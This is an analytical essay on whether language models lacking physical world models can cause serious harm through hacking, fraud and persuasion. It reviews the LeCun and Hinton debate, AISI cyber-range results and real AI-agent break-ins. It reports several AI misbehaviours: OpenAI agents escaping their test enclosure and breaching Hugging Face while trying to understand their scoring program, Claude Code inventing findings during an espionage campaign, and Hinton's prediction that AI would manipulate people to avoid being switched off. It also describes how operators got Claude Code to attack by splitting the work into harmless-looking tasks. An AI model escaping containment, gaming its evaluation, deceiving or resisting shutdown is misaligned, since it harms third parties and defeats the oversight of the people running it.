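# Dangerous AI without physical-world competence: hacking, persuasion, fraud, market manipulation and software sabotage

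## The argument from missing world models and the reply to it

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text and code. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous these systems could become. Some skeptics argue that training on millions of descriptions of kitchens and chemical plants has not given language models a reliable sense of what happens when somebody tips a glass or opens a valve. They conclude that a system with so little knowledge of the physical world cannot do it much harm.

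The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which builds what he thinks should replace language models. He therefore has both a commercial and a scientific stake in the argument.

His opponents answer that a great deal of harm requires no physical action. Hacking, persuasion, fraud, market manipulation and software sabotage all work through text and code, where language models are most competent. A skeptic can accept this and still argue that a real catastrophe would require competence in the physical world.

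### What a world model is

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what follows from an action. LeCun gave a compact definition in a lecture of April 2026, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) records: given the present state of the world and an action one imagines taking, the model predicts the next state. In symbols,

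s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

where s(t) is the state at time t, a(t) is the action and f is the world model. Planning then means running f forward over several imagined sequences of actions and choosing the sequence that ends nearest the goal. The state can leave out most of the world. As LeCun explained in an interview of March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, it has to hold only what matters for the plan.

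LeCun's physical example in that interview was a water bottle, which anyone can picture after a quarter turn without using words. A digital example is an administrator who is about to delete a configuration file shared by several programs and can foresee which of them will fail at the next restart. LeCun gave a social example himself, saying that when he writes a post, he imagines how a reader will react, or starts from the reaction he wants and works back to the wording. He added that this sort of thinking is "really close to language", which is a major concession because a swindler thinks in the same way.

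Many writers reserve the term "world model" for models of the physical world. The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a policy primer, contrasts systems that learn from text with world models, which aim to learn the dynamics of the physical world. In that usage, language models lack a world model more or less by definition, so we can't infer from this what they can do to a bank. It's better to ask which worlds a given system can predict, and how well.

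Language models' understanding of the world may well be uneven. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues that they contain many implicit models of particular subjects, some of them equivalent for practical purposes to the ones people use, but nothing that reliably connects them. People also switch between models. A biologist predicting what a hormone will do to a patient uses rules of thumb about hormones rather than chemistry. Language models switch with less control, so one that can calculate the kinetic energy of a ball in a Harry Potter novel may not firmly separate physics from fiction. If that is right, a system could be very bad at handling dishes and good at working with computer networks. The reply to LeCun depends on something like this being true, but uneven understanding doesn't guarantee competence outside the physical world. Language models have also made mistakes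 in chess and other formal domains that involve no physics.

### LeCun's argument

Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this.

1. Language carries too little information about physical reality for a system to learn from text how that reality works.
2. Language models therefore lack four things, or have them only in a primitive form: an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.
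3. A house cat has all four, so language models have less of the common sense needed for acting in the world than a cat does.
4. A system that cannot plan is no serious threat.

In the 2024 interview, LeCun supported the first premise with a calculation. A large language model learned from about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received roughly fifty times as much data as the model.

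That ratio has not held up. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, notes by a reader who checked the figures, cites an estimate of the optic nerve's data rate that is about ten times lower. LeCun's more recent numbers, reported in Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, are based on the lower rate and a larger body of text.

| LeCun's inputs | Text for one model | Vision of a four-year-old | Ratio |
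|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 16,000 hours × 20 MB/s ≈ 1,150 TB | about 58 |
| More recent | 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 TB | 16,000 hours × 2 MB/s ≈ 115 TB | about 2 |

(LeCun rounds these products for the child to 1,000 and 100 terabytes.) His argument therefore no longer depends on the volume of data. He now argues that the child and the machine have had about the same amount, but only the child learned about gravity and object permanence. This claim is about the kind of information text contains and how different learners use it. It may be true, but it is harder to quantify. Fridman fairly objected at the time that language is already highly compressed, so a learner may get more information from a byte of text than from a byte of visual data.

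A technical argument supports the second premise. A model that predicts text chooses from a finite list of tokens and can give each a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. LeCun pointed out that when a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the weave of the carpet about to come into view. Even if he is right, he is contrasting discrete symbols with a continuous, noisy world, and commands, source code, bank transfers and chat messages are all discrete. His argument explains why a language model might fail with a camera feed but gives no reason to expect it to fail at a command line. LeCun partly concedes this. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he acknowledged at a conference in July 2026 that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them useless on signals from video or industrial sensors.

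Others reject the premise. In a late 2025 debate with LeCun, summarised by The Decoder, Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. He compared next-word prediction with evolution, in which a simple rule produces complicated things at scale. Hinton had gone further in May 2023, when TechTarget quoted him as saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had "sort of common sense knowledge about everything".

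The comparison with cats entered the argument in 2023 and became famous the next year. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes the fullest version. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, which makes 1.6 trillion connections, close to the number of adjustable weights in the largest language models of the day. LeCun argues that since the models are similar in size but have far less sense, they must be missing something basic. Language Log objected that a synapse is far more complicated than a weight, and its readers added that much of a cat's brain is used to control movement. A simpler problem is that the comparison measures how far machines are from animal intelligence, not what they could do to people. A cat has all four abilities but poses little threat to people, and it can't write a convincing letter from somebody's bank.

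LeCun took the fourth step most openly in 2024. That May, a departing OpenAI researcher urged work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that researchers should first find even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outthink a cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In October, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would grow smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. According to The Decoder's account of the 2025 debate, the inference is that language models cannot truly plan and so pose no existential threat at present.

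Both of those statements are about the survival of humanity. "No serious threat" does not follow from "no existential threat", and LeCun's own remarks on the broader claim are mixed. In the Brown lecture he complained that almost none of the current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and said that this "might be dangerous". (An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again.) In an interview that French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* introduces, he calls language models intrinsically unsafe. A missing world model, then, makes a system bad at scheming but also more likely to cause damage by accident.

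LeCun still holds the same conclusion. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026 at which he called language models very limited and judged scenarios of mass cyberattack or AI-run bioterrorism unrealistic in the short term. He thinks only an AI superior to humans could bring such dangers, and he does not expect one within three years. Two weeks later, he was interviewed about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did what people had asked of them, inside badly designed enclosures, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October he similarly attributed the incidents to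 faults in existing safeguards, which better architecture and security engineering could fix. In 2024 he had said that language models "can't really reason", but in Seoul he said that AI can now prove theorems, while robots still fail at chores that many ten-year-olds manage untaught. His argument has since narrowed mostly to the physical world.

### The reply in three claims

Hinton gave the best-known version of the reply at a conference in May 2023, just after leaving Google. He imagined a system that had learned manipulation from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli. Even if such systems could not pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* also reports his example that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without ever going there.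 Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reports his prediction that AI will use such skills to avoid being switched off. Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* (2025) reports that he still considers emotional manipulation a greater threat than violent machines.

Hinton was speaking of systems "much smarter than us", a condition that people who repeat his remark tend to drop. LeCun agrees that such systems would be different but denies that language models are on the way to becoming them, so the two men are partly arguing about different systems. The argument that the computer security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) makes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* doesn't depend on AI being smarter than people. He judges that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks and produce convincing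 fake content, and he has in mind ordinary human attackers using them.

The reply runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Digital and social harm needs little of what language models lack.
2. The ability to do such harm arrives before physical competence, meaning the ability to bring about intended results in the material world, whether by robots, laboratories, factories or control of equipment.
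3. Such harm can reach the scale of catastrophe without physical competence.

The first claim gets some support from the way agents work. In Rescorla's description, a program around the model gives it a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, returns the result and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Such an agent can often manage without foresight because it can try a command, read the error message and try another, whereas a robot that drops a plate can't undo the damage. But trial and error is risky in the digital world too, because failed attempts leave traces for defenders to find, and a fraudster who makes a mistake with a victim seldom gets another chance. The strongest evidence for the claim would therefore be agents that complete long tasks in unfamiliar networks, recovering from failed steps without human help, or models that persuade real people to make high-stakes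 decisions at least as well as skilled humans do. The claim would be weaker if agents managed single steps but failed at long sequences of them, if a human turned out to have done the planning in every successful attack, or if persuasion that worked in surveys failed once money was at stake.

The second claim is that AI will become competent at digital attacks before it becomes competent at physical work. LeCun often points out that machines can pass bar exams but cannot fill a dishwasher, a version of Moravec's paradox (what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and the reverse). He presents this as proof of how little the machines understand, but it is also good evidence for the claim, which predicts that machines will master text and code before manual tasks. Testing the claim properly requires a common standard, such as the performance of a paid professional in each field, and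 the dates when machines reached it. Robots that reached that standard at about the same time as digital attackers would refute the claim. So would a long stall in digital ability that ended only once models learned physics, which is what we should expect if planning is a single faculty that grows out of physical experience. Even if the claim is true, a lead of one year would matter much less than a lead of ten.

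The third claim needs the most evidence. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Extinction, permanent loss of human control and takeover scenarios are separate matters. Evidence for the claim would include digital disruptions that have already come near that scale, or cases where attackers wrecked machinery through the computers that run it. It should also include a threat model, that is, a stated path from the AI's capability to the harm, in which no step requires the AI to understand a physical process. Evidence against the claim would be a record showing that engineers repaired even the worst disruptions within days, at a cost far below the threshold, or that each attack on machinery depended on specialists who knew the plant.

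Hinton's levers make the third claim hard to test, because a person persuaded to pull a lever supplies the physical competence herself. Counting her competence as the AI's own would make the claim false whenever anybody is persuaded to do anything. Never counting it would make the claim too easy to satisfy, because people run nearly everything. A workable test is how much the AI itself has to know about the material process. A forged message can persuade a clerk to release a payment without explaining any physics. A recruit who has agreed to make a dangerous substance does need correct instructions, and if the AI supplies them, it is using its own understanding of the physical world. Hinton recognized some of this dependence in the same 2023 talk, when he said that an AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running".

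### The skeptic's strong and fallback positions

The strong position infers from language models' lack of a world model that they are not dangerous. LeCun came close to this position in his Paris talk. He dismissed mass cyberattack along with the other dangers and, according to Alliancy, said language models are far from posing such dangers because they understand the physical world poorly. The strong position makes the testable prediction that language models will be bad at causing serious digital harm, and will stay bad however much their developers scale them up. Good evidence for the first claim would therefore refute it, whether or not the other two hold.

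The fallback position concedes that AI agents can break into systems and that models can deceive people and take their money, but holds that none of this grows into a catastrophe unless something competent acts in the physical world. The first two claims can both be true without refuting the fallback, and only the third bears on it. The fallback is also the more reasonable of the two positions, because it matches the ordinary intuition that when computers fail, people switch them off, restore the backups and go back to paper for a week.

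LeCun's October remarks come close to the fallback argument without stating it. He no longer disputes that agents broke into other people's systems, but he is calm because he thinks good engineering would have stopped them. That is reassuring only if the defender can do the engineering. A laboratory might be able to build better enclosures for its own agents, while a hospital with old software might not be able to keep out an attacker who has no wish to contain its agents. Rescorla thinks the present balance in cybersecurity favours attackers and may continue to for some time.

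## Two simulated network attacks, one on an office and one on an industrial plant

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced AI models, often before release. It runs some of these tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. One range imitates a company's office network, and another includes the controls of an industrial plant. Together they allow a rough test of the first claim, that causing digital and social harm requires few of the abilities that language models lack. If LeCun is right that language models cannot plan, agents built on them should fail in both ranges. If the models lack only knowledge of the physical world, the agents should succeed in the office network and fail at the plant.

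The dates of the results also matter for the second claim, that AI develops digital ability before physical competence. Neither range provides evidence for or against the third claim, about catastrophe, because attacks on a simulated network harm no patients or customers and lead to no repair bills.

### The two ranges and the results

The simulated office network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers on four subnets, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and describes a fairly plain agent with standard security tools. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person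 about 20 hours.

"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling systems. It has only seven steps, and the attacker must get through ordinary IT systems before reaching the controls.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it could not finish Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model had finished both.

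| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | about 22 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |

The two Mythos results caused some confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the first checkpoint was internal and that Anthropic gave the stronger version to its partner companies in April. People who said Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at the weaker checkpoint's results.

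Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with 26% to 88%, so the apparent doubling on the office range could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the first complete runs of both ranges, since every earlier model had failed every time.

### Why the early failure at the plant says little about physics

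In April, the best model available, Mythos Preview, completed the simulated attack on the office but failed at the one on the plant, Cooling Tower. AISI reported that the model got stuck on Cooling Tower's IT sections and cautioned against concluding that it was bad at attacking operational technology. GPT-5.5 got stuck on the IT steps too. The April results therefore support the skeptics less than they seemed to, because failing at the IT steps doesn't show that a model is bad at attacking operational technology.

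We should be just as careful about the success in May, because completing an attack on a simulated plant is mostly evidence of skill with control software. The simulated plant is a program. The attacker reads numbers and sends commands, and other software calculates how the equipment responds. Some knowledge of industrial processes may help the attacker choose which value to change, but the simulation can leave out worn bearings, relief valves that open mechanically, and technicians who investigate a strange noise.

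Tests on real equipment are somewhat better. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack an isolated laboratory network that stood in for a factory, with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives. In the last test they found the arm, took administrative control of it and, after a human gave the approval required before any physical effect, moved it. In one run the models got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

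One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models often got around such obstacles, mostly by using the devices' own communication protocols and default passwords. This is further evidence that an attacker can get far into a factory's systems with very little understanding of physics. But sending a movement command to a robot arm is much easier than using the arm to pick up a glass, and none of the reported results required the models to predict what a movement would do to the product, the machine or a bystander.

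### How reliable each step has to be

A chain of 32 steps sounds like a demanding test of planning, and a simple calculation gives some idea of how demanding. Suppose that the steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the next, and that a single failure ends the run. If p is the chance of completing one step, the chance of completing all 32 is p^32. Setting this equal to the two success rates gives

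p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

p = 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

A 30% success rate therefore implies about 96% reliability per step, and 60% implies about 98%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the number of complete runs. This is one reason agents can seem incapable of long tasks and then start finishing them a model or two later.

These percentages depend on how many steps the attack is divided into. If we count the nine milestones of The Last Ones instead, a 30% success rate implies only 87% reliability per milestone. The same rate on Cooling Tower's seven steps implies 84%. Each of the plant's steps may contain more work, so the lower figure doesn't show that physics makes them harder.

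The April results also don't fit the assumption that every step is equally hard. Under that assumption, the average run would have completed about 18 steps, but the actual average was 22. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each, compared with a prediction of about 12. Since the failures came later than predicted, it looks as though a few hard steps stopped the agent, rather than the same small risk of failing at every step.

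Retries are a bigger problem for the calculation. An agent that fails at something can usually try again, so one failure doesn't end the run. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the agent has k tries, it completes the step with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is one half and the agent gets five tries per step, it completes each step about 97% of the time and all 32 steps about 36% of the time. An agent that is wrong in half of its attempts could therefore match the April result, so reliable steps are not good evidence of foresight. However, the formula overstates how much retries help, because an agent with a mistaken idea about the network may make the same mistake five times.

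### What makes a network easier than a kitchen, and what makes it harder

LeCun's planner needs an accurate world model (the f in his formula), but an agent on a network can often act first and then read the resulting state on the screen.

This works because an agent can query a computer for its running programs or user accounts and get the answer in text, whereas a robot has to judge from a camera image whether a glass is full. Mistakes also show up sooner. A failed login produces an error message within a second or so, while a bad weld may look fine for months. In a range without defenders, a failed login usually has no consequences.

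Training material also covers computer work in more detail than physical skills. Administrators and programmers do much of their work in text, so manuals, source code, error messages and forum posts record it thoroughly, while people rarely write down physical skills such as how firmly to grip an egg.

A study by the security company Frenos shows how much the feedback matters. Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems, and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans about nine times in ten. Frenos has some interest in alarming results because it sells security, yet it also found that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A written plan can carry such a mistake through to the end, whereas an agent on a live network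 discovers it as soon as a machine refuses the login.

Networks are also harder than kitchens because much of their state is hidden, and an attacker can observe only what is accessible from the machines it already controls. The agent also needs a long and accurate memory, since a password found in the first hour may be useful only in the tenth, on a different machine. *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of attack scenarios from the AI testing company Irregular, tests for these weaknesses: drifting from the original goal, taking the wrong branch, and acting on a state that the network could not be in. Irregular observes that models can do well on individual tasks and still fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors.

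Defenders add another difficulty. Unlike an object that a robot picks up, a security team can resist by locking accounts, disconnecting machines and planting false information. Some actions on a network are also irreversible. An agent that crashes the only machine through which it has access can't recover by trying again, so it has to predict the crash beforehand.

### The objection from chess

LeCun's argument is about the physical world, so its supporters can accept that language models do well on networks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes a broader argument that covers networks too. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a lasting, stable and updatable internal representation of the things in some part of the world. He argues that language models have no proper world model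 of anything, and his main example is chess.

Chess involves no physics. Its rules are public, and every large model was presumably trained on them and on records of many games. Yet Marcus writes that language models play well only in the opening, where they can copy familiar moves, and that by the middle of the game they often attempt illegal ones. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but one of his readers later sent him a game in which it made that move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3, a newer model trained to reason, to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another.

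The programmer Yossi Kreinin describes a similar experience in *LLMs aren't world models*, written as yosefk (2025). He deliberately plays weak chess moves, which the model has rarely seen, and by about the tenth move it tries to move a knight that isn't there. He says outright that his point extends beyond the physical world. If a model can't keep track of chess pieces after reading so much about chess, he argues, it can't keep track of a program either, so language models will never handle large code bases on their own.

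This is a better objection to the first claim than anything in LeCun's argument. It predicts that an agent will lose track of 20 computers much as it loses track of 32 chess pieces. The complete runs of The Last Ones count heavily against that prediction. Marcus and Kreinin both wrote in 2025 about older models, but I doubt that progress at chess explains the difference. A chatbot that plays from a list of moves has to reconstruct the board at every turn, whereas an agent that forgets which accounts exist on a network can look them up again.

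Marcus partly concedes this when he calls external tools such as web search a partial workaround. He can still argue that the model inside the agent has no stable picture of the network and relies on the machines to supply one. That may be true, but it would help the network's owner only where the agent can't check its beliefs or where a defender feeds it false answers.

Kreinin's prediction about large programs has not held up well either. Epoch AI collected reports from companies that used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, and the model found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested code. In curl, a widely used and unusually well-audited program, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding a flaw in a large program is easier than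 maintaining the whole program, but both are difficult without some understanding of how the parts fit together.

### Agents that lost their way in 2025, and what changed

A year before the AISI results, the objection from chess was fairly accurate about network attacks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers and gave agents five attempts at each. The best ordinary agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and wrote its own commands, captured at least one target in only 3 of the 40 networks.

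The researchers then read the logs from a smaller set of networks. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of what this type of agent did was irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Its record of the attack also became cluttered. In one run it issued 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. The researchers thought such long records probably made it hard for the model to stick to a plan.

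Their remedy, Incalmo, required the model only to choose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carried them out. Other programs kept a database of everything discovered and suggested routes to the target. With this help, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and even small, cheap models did well.

Singer and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time on ten of the networks. Models succeeded on one to five fewer networks without access to the database and the suggested routes, and on none without the broad tasks. Keeping records for the model therefore helped, but bundling small actions into larger ones helped more. Human designers had done that bundling, so people had arguably supplied a good part of the planning.

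In the three remaining failures, the model did not seem to understand that a scan from inside a network can find machines that a scan from outside cannot. This is a gap in its understanding of a digital environment and involves no physics.

By 2026 the best models needed less help. The agent in The Last Ones writes its own commands, and its main memory aid is a procedure that condenses the record when it grows too long. Part of the improvement comes from bigger budgets. Singer and colleagues stopped each attempt, which cost up to $15, after 75 minutes, while AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. The networks differ too, so 3 in 40 and 6 in 10 aren't directly comparable. But on the same range and with the same budget, Mythos Preview got six steps further on average than Opus 4.6, so the models themselves had improved.

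Long attacks remained difficult for a while. On CyScenarioBench, where only complete runs count, Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and, as of June 2026, 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success on AISI's smaller, self-contained hacking tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, close to the rate that the research organisation METR finds for general software work. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

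It is unclear how far they beat them, because AISI had run out of hard enough tasks. Only six took a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Only a little over a third of the tasks have human timings, and experts estimated the rest. The direction is still fairly secure, because leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If models needed physical experience before they could plan, we would expect a long stall, and these results don't look like one.

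### What happens when somebody is watching

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also gave the agents access to the network and told them to attack it. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

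The missing penalty matters a lot because the agents' main advantage is that they can try again. The imaginary agent that gets half of its attempts right would fail about 27 times in a complete run of 32 steps. If each failure had a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack, about 59% of those otherwise successful runs would survive. With a 10% chance, about 7% would. When failures are that likely to alert a defender, an agent needs the foresight that LeCun says it lacks.

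AISI's next major test partly addressed this objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

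The agents' methods are more awkward for Marcus than their score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is hard to explain as copying familiar methods, since the designers themselves knew of no route. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

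Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. A configuration error let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting through networks but not noticeably better at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, against 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

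Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that Zero Energy does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. But many real networks are not fully hardened. Given the security practices his organisation commonly finds, Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Real intrusions are better evidence of how large that share might be.

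## Real break-ins carried out by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

From 2025 onwards, AI agents also broke into the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to be tested. In four of these cases, there is enough evidence to distinguish what the agents did from what people did. These cases mainly support the first claim, and more strongly where people did less of the planning. The strongest support would be agents beating defenders who were watching and responding, which AISI's ranges did not test.

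### An espionage campaign with people in charge

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In November it announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology and financial companies. According to Dagens PS's *Cyberattacker ökar kraftigt när hackare tar hjälp av AI*, Claude Code did much of the attacking itself, including mapping the targets, exploiting weaknesses and extracting data. The operators had told it they were security consultants doing legitimate tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

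Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and said the group got into a small number of its targets. If people did only 10 to 20% of the usual work, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations. But Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had invented some of its findings, so the operators had to check the successes it reported. If checking raised the human share from 10% to 20%, the team could attack only five times as many organisations instead of ten.

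Some security experts doubted the account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, who wanted to see logs and asked why the models complied with these attackers so much more readily than with everyone else. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, accepted that AI sped up the work of a tiny fraction of attackers and probably cut their labour costs, but he did not think it meaningfully changed the threat.

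The share of the work Claude did is also a poor measure of how much of the thinking it did. Dividing an attack into tasks is a good part of the planning, and here people did that, partly to hide their purpose from the model. A skeptic can therefore argue that humans planned the campaign and Claude carried it out, which makes this the weakest of the four cases for the first claim.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

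In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, though nobody had intended an attack. The agents had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them while OpenAI tested their hacking ability. OpenAI said they used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities, Khaama Press reports.

METR published its findings on the incident in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

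OpenAI's enclosure failed to contain its agents, and OpenAI was slow to notice. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, according to its August technical report.

This is much better evidence for the first claim than the espionage campaign, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target or drew up a route to it. Breaking into another company to learn about a scoring program is also a plan with at least two stages, which is awkward for anyone who says that language models can't plan. But we should be careful about crediting each agent with foresight. Suppose that a single agent had only one chance in a thousand of finding a way out, and that the agents' chances were independent. The probability that at least one of 1,200 would find it is

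1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

and a shared board lets the others copy whatever the lucky one found. (Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their chances are not really independent and the true figure would be lower.) A large group can therefore do what looks like planning even when most of its members are guessing.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He accuses the company of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about AI safety. OpenAI rejects both accusations and says that it investigated, strengthened its security and published technical and independent reports. In calling the safeguards inadequate, Bonta assumes, as LeCun does, that better ones would have worked. If a court agrees, it will have found that OpenAI could have contained its agents, without finding that they were incapable of doing harm.

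### One operator, 1,200 websites and $5,000

The third case involved an ordinary criminal with a small budget. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for unprotected installations of Cairn, an open-source platform on which several AI agents work on a problem together. He found about two dozen that hackers were using, and he could watch the hackers work. Reuters reported his findings on 19 October 2026, and NDTV republished the full story as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

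The busiest operator, who wrote in Chinese, started on 25 September. The operator picked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, described some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and left the rest to the agents. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* reports that some tasks ran for over five days.

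Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. The cost per breached site is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17

success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%

cost per breach = $4.17 / 0.083 ≈ $50

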